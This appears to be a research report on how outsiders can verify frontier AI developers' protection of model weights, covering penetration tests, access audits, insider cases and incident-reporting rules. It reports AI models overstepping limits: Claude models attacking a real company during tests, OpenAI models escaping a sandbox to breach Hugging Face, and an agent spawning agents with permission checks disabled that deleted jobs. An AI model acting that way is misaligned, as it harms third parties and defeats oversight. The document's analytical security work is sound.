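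OpenAI's bounty does cover flaws in its security, and the rewards have risen quickly. OpenAI raised its reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security*). It now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

Larger rewards should attract better researchers, but $172,000 is small compared with the value of the weights. Ten professionals who split it would get $17,200 each for what might be months of work, and nothing if they failed. A criminal who stole the weights could probably sell them for far more. So if nobody claims the top reward, that shows at most that nobody willing to accept that price has found a way in.

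### Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic

The most public attack test of an AI developer so far became known on October 26, 2026. Cathedral, a security startup founded a few months earlier by four former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. It was working under a bug bounty programme, in which Anthropic rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. The Washington Post saw a draft of Cathedral's report, and most other accounts rely on the Post's story.

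Cathedral's agents exploited flaws in other companies' business software, the kind that any large firm uses for sales, personnel and IT. They did not go through Claude or the systems that run it. Cathedral said that the agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, Anthropic's internal chat service. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that some of those messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has named the software or described the flaws.

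Anthropic confirmed the break-in but said the researchers reached only a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records, and did not reach customers' conversations, source code or model weights (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the flaws (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

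The two companies disagree about three things:

- **How long it took.** Logan Graham, who leads cybersecurity at Anthropic, said that the hack took "several days". Anthropic's fuller account is that Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to its suppliers' products. Both figures could be right if Cathedral counted only the successful route.
- **Whether Cathedral followed the rules.** Graham called the approach "unusual and out of scope" because it relied on several flaws in other companies' products, and Anthropic says that Cathedral did not disclose all of its testing. Cathedral says that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.
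- **How serious it was.** Cathedral called the findings a wake-up call for every company in America. Anthropic says that it exaggerated what they mean for national security.

Both sides benefit if their own account is believed. Cathedral sells security services and gains from a dramatic story, and Yildirim notes that its chief executive, a former Pentagon official, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to play down the incident. No independent party has published an examination of the records.

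#### What it shows about the weights

The break-in does not refute Anthropic's claims about its weights, because nobody says that Cathedral reached them. It doesn't show that the weights are well protected either. Failure to reach them would be reassuring if Cathedral had spent months trying, but it has not said publicly that it tried, and researchers who limit themselves to the minimum of data would presumably stop well short of the weights.

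Cathedral's days of testing Anthropic's own software produced a better result for the company. The test was short, but it came back clean, and the team was good enough to get in elsewhere. By the reasoning above, this should slightly raise confidence, and only in the software that Cathedral attacked.

What the agents did reach could help someone steal the weights. A thief could use internal messages and meeting transcripts to learn who has access and to write one of those people a convincing message. Access to IT systems might also help, depending on which ones. The thief would still have to get past controls such as approval by a second person and limits on outgoing data, and Cathedral's published claims don't indicate whether these would have held. Suppose such a break-in would succeed at 80% of developers whose weights are vulnerable and at 50% of those whose weights are safe. An observer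 who started at even odds should then put the chance that the weights are vulnerable at about 62%. The percentages are invented, but the size of the change seems about right, which would make the incident only modest evidence against Anthropic.

An unnamed US official drew a bolder conclusion, telling the Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. That is fair for the business systems and, if anything, understated, since a capable state could probably have got into them already. But it doesn't follow that China could get the weights. The official's worry applies better to Anthropic's training secrets, which people discuss in chat messages and meetings.

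The dispute about scope may matter most for anyone judging such tests. A company has good reasons to exclude its suppliers' products from its bounty, since it can't give strangers permission to attack software that belongs to someone else, but real attackers don't need permission. In its 2025 threat analysis, Anthropic listed the exploitation of other companies' services among the ways thieves might get sensitive data out. If a bounty's rules exclude a route that the company's own analysts consider dangerous, a lack of reports about that route is not evidence that it is secure.

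Anthropic's account of its monitoring is encouraging but incomplete. The company noticed "some" of the activity, which implies that it missed the rest. It has not said how long the agents were inside before the first alarm.

A week later, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its defences, using OpenAI's models and working with its staff. Yildirim mentions a recent reason for OpenAI to be concerned, an "ethical hack" in September that exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts. An arrangement like this can give testers far better access than a bounty does, but it also makes Cathedral a partner chosen, and perhaps paid, by the company it is testing. The public will learn about the security of the weights only if OpenAI lets the testers try to obtain them and report publicly how far they got.

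### What a useful public statement would contain

A reader who sees a clean result needs to estimate how likely the test was to find a weakness. The facts that this takes are mostly harmless to publish. For an imaginary developer, the testing firm might write:

> Eight testers worked from March 2 to May 29 for a fixed fee paid by the developer. They tried to copy a decoy file stored with the weights of the developer's most capable model. They began with an ordinary employee's account and used commercially available AI systems. They were allowed to attack the training cluster, the research systems and the public service, but not the cloud provider's buildings or staff, or two business-software suppliers. Four managers knew about the exercise. The testers did not obtain the file, but they gained administrator rights on one research system, which the defenders noticed after six days. The developer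 has since repaired that weakness, and the testers confirmed the repair. The developer checked this statement for security risks but could not change its conclusions.

A reader would learn from this that the result is fairly good evidence about security against outside criminals and ordinary employees, weak evidence about security against researchers who already work with the weights, and no evidence about security against the cloud provider's staff. Readers could also compare the six days with the time it would take to copy the weights out. Little of this would help a thief break in.

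The statement would be stronger evidence if the developer had announced the exercise before it began and promised that the firm would report on it whatever the result, because readers would then notice if no report appeared.

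## Who is able to test a developer against a state's hackers?

A failed test attack is good evidence only about attackers no more capable than the testers. So a developer that wanted to show it could stop a state's hackers would need testers roughly as capable as those hackers.

Testers first need skill and resources. RAND describes a standard state operation as 100 people working for a year. Testers also need to know how states operate, or they may spend their time on routes that no state would use. They need legal authority, because breaking into a company's computers without permission is a crime. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to do this. Testers must be independent enough to report an embarrassing result. The developer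 also has to trust them not to keep or leak what they find, since a successful team finishes with a working plan for stealing the weights.

Few organisations have all of these. Intelligence agencies know most about state hacking, but they also collect software flaws for their own use, while the firms that developers trust are usually firms that developers pay. These ratings are judgements from the public record:

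| Candidate | Skill and resources | Knowledge of state methods | Independence from the developer | Trust with the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency (NSA) | Very high | Very high | Mixed: it is a customer | Doubtful: it has its own uses for flaws |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | High | Very high | Fairly high | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | High on models, unproven on networks | Mostly what other agencies share | Fairly high, but developers grant its access | Fairly good |
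| UK AI Security Institute | High on models, unproven on networks | Mostly what other agencies share | Fairly high, but developers grant its access | Fairly good |
| Specialist firms such as Irregular | High, but small | Partial | Low: developers are customers | Good, under contract |
| Large security consultancies | High | Good, from investigating real break-ins | Moderate: they have many other clients | Good, under contract |
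| Rival developers | High | Partial | No loyalty, but a motive to find fault | Poor |

Legal authority is missing from the table because it hardly differs. All of these candidates would currently need the developer's consent.

### What government testers have done

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and protects American military ones. Its AI Security Center, now renamed, aims to promote secure AI in national security systems and among defence contractors, according to the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*. The agency offers contractors free penetration tests, so a developer with defence contracts might qualify. But the NSA has not announced a test of any AI developer's own network.

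The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), part of the annual defence law, requires the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI from theft by states. The director may work with companies "on a voluntary basis" but gains no power to test them. An earlier congressional bill for an "AI Security Playbook" was more specific, mentioning model weights and the vetting of staff.

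CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute mostly test what models can do and how well their safeguards hold up. CAISI came closest to testing a developer's own security in 2025, when it found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CyberScoop reported that CAISI's researchers could take over another user's agent half the time by combining the flaws with a known way of hijacking AI agents. The flaws put customers at risk but did not provide a way to reach the weights. The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025, and OpenAI gave it models with the safeguards removed.

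CAISI's work in 2026 has a similar focus. A factbox from the security publication teiss describes tests of GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for defensive security work, and a plan with Microsoft for shared datasets. Anthropic has given CAISI unreleased models to test. Developers will evidently trust a government body with sensitive models, though letting it attack their networks would be a much bigger step.

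The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. It approves private firms to test British government systems, and in 2023 it published guidelines on secure AI development with American and other agencies. It has not publicly reported attacking an AI developer's systems to test them.

### RAND's proposals for government help

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), recommends that government hackers test AI companies' defences. Some government teams draw on classified intelligence to imitate particular states. They can also take longer than commercial teams, whose tests typically last two or three months. CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, once spent eight months testing another federal agency. Government teams already test defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure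 for free, so the study suggests they do the same for AI developers.

There may not be enough testers. The military's teams struggle to keep staff, and CISA's team shrank in early 2025. Developers may also refuse to be tested, because they worry about trade secrets, customers' privacy and disruption, or because a bad result could lead to regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the attackers work openly with the company's defenders. This would probably build trust and improve the defences, but it would give outsiders weaker evidence, since defenders who are watching the attack can't show that they would otherwise have noticed it.

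The study also suggests that the government could tell developers which states are targeting them and how. One industry expert complained that officials send too much technical data that companies can get for themselves and too little analysis for executives. The study further suggests that the government could check job candidates against its security databases and return a pass or fail. When chemical plants had a similar arrangement, it identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise think some measures needed to protect training methods from states may be impossible without government help.

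Mitch and colleagues compared 126 of RAND's security measures with five existing sets of standards and guidance, and found no detailed standard for exercises in which a team tries to break in and take the weights. An agency that agreed to run such an exercise would also have to write its own rules.

All of this help would be voluntary, and the study rates voluntary collaboration lowest of its four approaches for security. Only the strictest approach, in which Congress would create a regulator for high-risk developers, includes independent penetration tests by the government. This approach would also cost the industry the most, and the regulator might lack the expertise to keep its requirements up to date.

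*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, RAND's lead author on weight security, calls for quarterly "live-fire" exercises led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA. These would be closer to a real attack, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins, deception and insiders' passwords, and developers would have to fix critical findings quickly. The agencies might hesitate to use their best methods, however, because they could no longer rely on a flaw for spying once a developer had repaired it and told the software's maker.

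### What the White House ordered in June 2026

The June 2 executive order directs the NSA and other agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. It also directs them to design a voluntary scheme through which developers can give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order's stated policy includes protecting American intellectual property from theft, but it has no provision for testing developers' own security.

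The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a memorandum signed three days later, comes closer. It gave agencies 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the companies' technology. This is more modest than the directive described in Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), which was to guard leading models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. The partnerships "may include" shared intelligence, help with vetting and "joint AI red-team exercises", which could mean attacks on a developer's network or just more tests of models. Neither document requires anyone to publish the results of a security test.

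### Private testers and their customers

Irregular is probably the best-known specialist. It tests AI models' hacking abilities for developers, including Anthropic, and sells security assessments. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, is one of the six people who wrote the RAND study that defined the security levels. The study's SL3 benchmark calls for tests by an elite outside team, which a firm like Irregular could sell.

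This is a real conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that the advice is wrong. RAND also drew on many other experts, and a security study would normally recommend outside testing. The more serious problem is that developers pay the firms that test them. A firm that depends on a handful of developers could lose much of its income by publishing a damning report about one of them.

Large consultancies have more clients, so they have less to fear from losing one. Those that investigate break-ins also learn how states operate from the evidence left behind, although they see only operations that were detected. But large consultancies can have other conflicts of interest. For example, Google has owned Mandiant, one of the best-known of these firms, since 2022, so OpenAI would be hiring a competitor's subsidiary to test its security.

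Rival developers understand these systems better than almost anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and developers share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum. But no company is likely to let a competitor search its research network for its most valuable files.

### When the tester makes the mistake

The 2026 incidents in which Claude models hacked outside companies began in test environments that Irregular had built. As Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains, the models had to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one case, a model attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name, and accessed several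 hundred rows of its data.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until July, when a similar incident at OpenAI led Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs. The search missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while assembling material for METR, which it had asked to investigate.

These were tests of the models, run on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, so they are not evidence that Irregular would be bad at attacking a developer. But they show that a specialist firm and a leading developer can both overlook a basic fault for months. In a test of weight security, the testers' computers might hold passwords and details of the developer's weak points, so a similar fault could help a thief.

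Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. These should make the testing safer, but inspection by a customer does not make a tester more independent. METR's investigation is a better example of how to check testers, because it includes access to records and to staff, who may share confidential information.

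### Does AI close the gap with states?

AI has made small teams of hackers much more capable. In July 2026, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a test environment and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In 2024, RAND's experts gave a lone professional at most a 40% chance of succeeding with such a flaw. The startup Cathedral was only a few months old when it broke into Anthropic's business systems.

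Anthropic's Mythos model was tested on US government systems. According to KIRO 7, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and he attributed this claim to the head of the NSA. The official who spoke to the Associated Press said only that the model found vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) distinguishes finding a weakness within hours from exploiting it within hours. The agencies also took part in the test, so it can't show what a private team would have achieved alone.

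A good private team with the best models can probably now do much of the software side of a state attack. AI helps far less with the rest. It can't replace an insider who has been a trusted employee for three years, physical tampering with equipment on its way to a data centre, or decades of intercepted messages. States also have the same tools. The NSA is using versions of Mythos to assess how well it can find weaknesses in Chinese and Russian networks, according to New York Times reporting relayed in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Private testers may be catching up with what states could do in 2024 while states move ahead.

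Private testers who rely on AI may also need a model with fewer safeguards, because released models often refuse to help with hacking. Only a developer can provide such a model, so the developer under test, or one of its competitors, would control the testers' main tool.

The models also don't reliably stay within bounds. When Anthropic recreated one of the 2026 incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Those models had always concluded that their surroundings were simulated, so the figures may not apply to real networks. Still, a developer would want close human supervision in place before running such a system near its weights.

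### The case against inviting intelligence agencies in

If AI can't replace knowledge of state methods, developers might have to ask the agencies that have it for help. But those agencies also want things from developers. The NSA's deputy director said in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable or alter an AI system the military depends on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

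Anthropic has already been in such a dispute. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it declined to relax limits on some military uses of its models, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of that decision. A list of Anthropic's security weaknesses would have been useful to the government during the dispute. There is no evidence that the NSA would misuse such a list, but a developer's lawyers would have to consider the possibility.

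The relationship could also make the agency too lenient, because an agency that relies on a model has a reason not to announce that the model's developer is insecure. Tom's Hardware, relaying a Financial Times report, says that a handful of Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA, helping it customise Mythos.

Agencies can also have their secrets stolen. In 2017, hackers published an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, and other attackers soon used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Foreign spies would want a plan for stealing a developer's weights at least as much as a tool like that.

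Another objection is that testers who got deep into a developer's systems might be able to read the enormous number of private conversations stored there. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties. Customers abroad may be even more unhappy that the NSA has had access to a developer's systems.

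A developer could reduce these risks by putting customers' data out of bounds and using a decoy file instead of the weights. It could also ask an agency to share what it knows without giving the agency access, which is roughly what financial regulators do.

### How banks divide the work

The Bank of England started CBEST, its scheme for testing banks and other important financial firms, in 2014. Under CBEST, intelligence about real attackers decides what the testers do:

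1. The firm and its supervisors agree which services matter most, such as payments.
2. Specialists in threat intelligence study who is likely to attack the firm and how, and write realistic scenarios. The NCSC can comment on their work.
3. Accredited testers carry out the scenarios on the firm's live systems, while only a few of its staff know.
4. The firm agrees a plan for repairs, and its supervisors follow it up.

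If the intelligence shows that a criminal group gets into banks by impersonating IT contractors, the testers would start by calling the help desk and stop once they could have sent a fraudulent payment. For an AI developer worried about North Korean job applicants, they might start with a new employee's laptop and stop once they reached the decoy file.

The firm pays the testers, as AI developers pay theirs, but its supervisors oversee the scope and see the results. TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank published in 2018, works similarly. EU law now requires selected financial firms to undergo such a test, normally every three years, with at least 12 weeks of active attack.

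The public sees little of this. The Bank of England publishes general lessons without naming firms. European authorities attest that a test followed the rules, not that the firm kept the attackers out. The Bank's summaries repeatedly describe ordinary faults, including weak passwords, excessive access rights and monitoring that misses intruders. If closely supervised banks still have these problems, AI developers probably do too. The summaries can't show how much the tests reduce real thefts, because there is no comparable group of untested banks.

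A similar scheme for AI could let the NSA or NCSC help write the scenarios while a private firm carried out the attack. The agency would not need to enter the developer's network or see the detailed findings. Private testers would still lack a state's secret tools, and some intelligence would be too sensitive to share even with people with security clearances. The scheme would also need a supervisor. American AI developers have no equivalent of the Bank of England, so they could refuse the test, or take it and ignore the findings.

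## Who can get at the weights, and how could that be checked?

An auditor can learn a lot about a developer's security by finding out who could reach the weights, without attacking its systems. If fewer people can reach them, a criminal group or foreign state has fewer people to bribe, threaten or impersonate. But "access" has several meanings, and a developer can honestly report very different numbers of people depending on which one it uses.

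### Four kinds of access

- **Using the model.** Customers have only this kind of access.
- **Being authorised to handle the weights.** Some researchers and engineers have permission to read, copy or change the files.
- **Administering the machines.** Administrators may have no permission to open the files, but they can often change the permissions, or the software that enforces them.
- **Physical access.** Technicians can open a server, remove a disk or attach equipment.

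An executive may have none of these and still be able to give orders to people who do.

Suppose a developer lets 40 people read its best model's weights at any time and another 300 request temporary permission. It employs 150 administrators. Its cloud providers employ another 400 administrators who manage the relevant machines, and 2,000 technicians and guards who can enter the halls where the machines are kept. These groups don't overlap.

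| Who counts as having access | Total |
|---|---|
| People who may read the weights at any time | 40 |
| Also those who may request temporary permission | 340 |
| Also the developer's administrators | 490 |
| Also the cloud providers' administrators | 890 |
| Also people who can physically reach the machines | 2,890 |

The developer could truthfully say that 40 people have access and a critic could say nearly 2,900, depending on what counts as access. The smaller figure leaves out people who could give themselves permission, and the larger one includes many guards who wouldn't know how to get anything out of a running server.

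### The November 2025 dispute

A public argument about whether Anthropic had broken its promise turned largely on this ambiguity. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. (The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's safety framework.) He argued as follows:

1. The ASL-3 Security Standard promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and it made no exception for teams at Anthropic's own cloud providers.
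2. Anthropic sends Claude's weights to many ordinary Amazon and Google data centres, and had just announced that it would use Microsoft's. Habryka inferred this from the regions in which the companies offered Claude.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it, a team could get almost unlimited physical access to a machine holding the weights. Its colleagues could alter the access logs, or redirect a new copy to a different machine.
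4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.

Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy, and he wanted to know whether the policy meant anything. He didn't call the probable violation reckless, and he wasn't sure whether good security at Anthropic would be good for the world.

He also thought such a theft unlikely, putting the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile in the next year at about 6%. Critics replied that the theft would be a felony and that a company would lose far more by getting caught than it could gain. But Anthropic had promised defences of a certain strength against certain attackers, and an attacker's lack of motive doesn't make those defences stronger.

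#### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 amendment, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

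Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that the amendment put this threat out of scope. The two replies are compatible because a company can apply the same protections everywhere without promising that they will stop everyone. But Karnofsky's answer is correct only if people at a cloud provider can count as "insiders".

He thought "insiders" could include people with authorised access who work for other organisations, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons whoever employs them. He found support for this reading in a definition from the US agency CISA. Habryka replied that everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its employees and contractors. Another participant searched RAND's study and found that it gave employees as an example of insiders, which leaves room for others, but that nearly every passage mentioned only employees.

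The text of the standard favours Habryka's reading. Anthropic defined insiders in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and it dealt with partners' environments under a separate criterion.

Habryka and Karnofsky also understood "access" differently. The footnote defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people in that group, and said that he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves. He didn't believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had that authorisation, and he wasn't sure why the footnote was worded as it was.

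This clarification revived Habryka's charge. If sophisticated insiders are only those authorised to handle the weights, the exclusion doesn't cover an Amazon technician or executive without that authorisation. Karnofsky agreed that partners' employees with physical access but no authorised access were in scope. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but said that this wasn't his call and that he didn't know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought the claim was probably false, but wrote that he didn't really know how to progress from there.

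#### Which disagreements were about words

| Disagreement | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Are a cloud provider's staff "insiders"? | Wording | A definition from Anthropic |
| Does "access" mean permission to handle the weights, or the ability to reach the machines? | Wording | A definition from Anthropic |
| How many people at the providers could reach the machines? | Fact | The providers' staff and permission lists |
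| Could a provider's team extract the weights if an executive ordered it? | Fact | A test on the real machines, with the provider's cooperation |
| Would an executive order it? | Forecast | Probably nothing in advance |

Anthropic could have settled the argument about wording with one sentence, but neither side could show the public decisive evidence about whether a team could extract the weights. Habryka relied on general knowledge of how hard it is to protect a computer from someone who can take it apart. He hadn't seen Anthropic's controls, and one participant complained that he had identified no specific weakness in them.

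Anthropic had the word of two employees and a list of controls that it requires of partners, including approval for access, audit logs and protection against insiders. These are good reasons to think that a lone technician would struggle. They are much weaker evidence about an executive who can instruct the people who run the controls. Habryka's reading of the promise was therefore the better one, but whether Anthropic had broken it remained unresolved. (Whether hardware can lock out even the provider is a separate technical question.)

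Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Three months later, in its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights" and still named corporate espionage among the threats its program aims to stop. The same argument could therefore start again.

### Approval by two people, for a limited time

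According to Anthropic's 2025 implementation report, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who steals one employee's password still has to get past the key and the approver.

The time limit reduces the number of accounts worth stealing at any moment. Suppose 200 engineers each need the weights for four hours, twice a month. With permanent access, all 200 accounts could open the weights at any time. With temporary access, the accounts would have a combined 1,600 hours of access in a month of about 730 hours, so on average about two could open the weights at once. Anthropic also requires the most powerful accounts on its cloud systems to log in again every hour, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen session.

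But an hour of access is long enough to steal the weights if nothing else slows the copying. At ten gigabits a second, a one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy. Temporary access therefore works best with a limit on outgoing data that makes copying take days.

Approvers can also approve requests they should reject, because they trust a colleague too much, don't understand the stated reason, or click "approve" out of habit. A dishonest engineer who can choose the approver needs only one accomplice. If the system instead picks at random from 100 approvers, a request has a 1% chance of reaching that accomplice, and anyone else who receives it may become suspicious.

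The rule also covers only people who have to request access to the weights. The program that serves customers uses the weights continuously, so requiring approval for each use would be impractical. An engineer who can change that program may therefore be able to reach the weights without making a request. Outsiders can't tell how well Anthropic has closed such routes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, the company listed ten controls on the weights but withheld its caveats on six, without identifying which.

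### An access audit, step by step

An auditor checking a claim such as "only 40 people can reach the weights" would start with the weight files and work outwards.

#### List the copies

The developer supplies a list of the copies of the weights, and the auditor looks for copies that aren't on it. Storage bills, training records and searches for very large files can reveal a forgotten backup. Records of chip use can reveal an unlisted model that someone is running. The auditor can also try to save a dummy file to an unapproved location. Anthropic says its systems prevent this for weights.

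Anthropic's February report includes an inventory of its models and the services that offer them. This is a useful start, but one service may hold copies of a model's weights in many data centres. A search of the company's systems can miss copies that somebody has compressed, renamed or split up, and it won't find copies that have already left those systems.

#### List everyone who can reach each copy

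For each copy of the weights, the auditor asks who can open it, and then who could give themselves that ability. Suppose the developer's list of authorised people contains only Ana, who has permission to read the file. Ben manages the permission system, so he could add himself. Chloe can change the program that loads the weights and Dan repairs the servers, so they might also be able to gain access.

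Software accounts, including those of AI agents, belong on the list too. The August commentary describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. A list of people alone would have missed these agents, although the incident wasn't a theft of weights.

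Even a complete list of permissions leaves out ways to reach the weights through unknown software flaws. It also won't show which executives could order Ben or Dan to help.

#### Compare the lists with the logs

The auditor should find a matching approval for each time somebody opened the weights. The auditor can also compare the record of who opened them with door records and records of outgoing data. If an account that isn't on the access list opened the weights, either the list is wrong or somebody has bypassed the controls.

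An auditor can't use logs to check activity that was never recorded. In the case of the deleted jobs, Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's AI use and discovered the problem only because of the deletions. The company believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. An auditor can test for such gaps by taking a few unusual actions, such as opening a decoy file from an account that rarely accesses the weights, and checking whether each action appears in the logs. Even a complete log shows which account was used, but not necessarily who was using it.

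#### Test whether anyone can alter the logs

If an administrator can copy the weights and then erase the record, the auditor can't rely on the previous comparison. The auditor can ask an administrator to try to delete a harmless test entry from the logs, and check that copies of the logs go straight to a system that different people run.

Cryptography can reveal changes to an access log. If each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, anyone who changes an old entry has to recalculate all the later codes. An outsider who has kept a recent code will then see that it no longer matches. But this protects only entries that exist, and copying the weights creates no entry if someone has switched off the logging first.

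#### Sample the approvals

A random sample can easily miss a single bad approval, so the auditor should also pick out the strangest ones: those granted within seconds or in the middle of the night, those between two people who always approve each other's requests, and those for someone about to leave the company. The auditor can interview the requester and the approver separately and compare their explanations with what the account did, but two careful accomplices could still produce flawless paperwork.

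#### Visit the partners

The developer can't let an auditor into someone else's data centre, so its contract with the provider has to give auditors a right to visit. The auditor would compare the list of people allowed in with the door records, watch what technicians do with failed disks, and check whether the provider applies the controls the developer requires. A site chosen at short notice has less time to prepare. These visits may become more important, because Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing power at providers whose security varies.

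A visit covers one or two sites out of many, for a day or two. Habryka doubted that even Anthropic could confirm that a provider's access logs and camera coverage were accurate, or that its servers were where it claimed. An outside auditor would have the same trouble. Visits can show whether an ordinary technician could walk out with a disk, but much less about what the provider's management could arrange.

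### Two recent insider cases

In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Officials believe the recorder was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the allegations and reports that the defence has asked the public to withhold judgment. OpenAI staff found the recorder plugged into the back of a television on about September 30, roughly two days after somebody installed it. Camera footage showed the engineer near the room on several dates, and prosecutors say he entered it without authorisation on October 5.

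TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, so the case isn't evidence that an engineer could steal them. But if the allegations are true, an employee was willing to spy on the company and could enter a room that was off limits to him. An audit limited to the weights would probably have missed this. Cameras provided a record that didn't depend on anyone's computer permissions. OpenAI found this recorder quickly, but one discovery doesn't show how many such devices companies miss.

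The contractors who used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model without permission in April 2026 had a different kind of access. They worked for companies that label data for Anthropic, and they exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key that let them send questions to several models. The Next Web reports that the route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned about the access from an outside tip and shut it off within 90 minutes.

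An auditor would have been right to leave these contractors off a list of people who could reach the weights. But Anthropic disclosed a wider weakness in vetting at the same time. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the about 50,000 people who had access to models through the company's human-feedback platforms. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of those vendors. That person would still have needed much more access to reach the weights.

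## Would the public learn of a theft or a serious breach?

Outsiders who can't inspect a developer's access records may learn of a theft only if somebody reports it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, and the public doesn't see the reports. European rules cover more thefts but also keep the reports confidential. US securities rules produce public reports that name the company, but only for publicly traded companies.

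### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). This includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, or exfiltration of them, "that results in death or bodily injury". The other reportable incidents are harm on a catastrophic scale, loss of control of a model resulting in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

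Suppose a criminal group copies the weights of a developer's best model, and the developer finds out four days later. Nobody has been hurt, so the developer doesn't have to tell California about the theft. If someone uses the stolen model a year later to make a poison that injures people, the developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. But it would first have to learn that the poisoner had used its model. By then, officials would have lost a year they could have spent looking for the thief or preparing for an attack.

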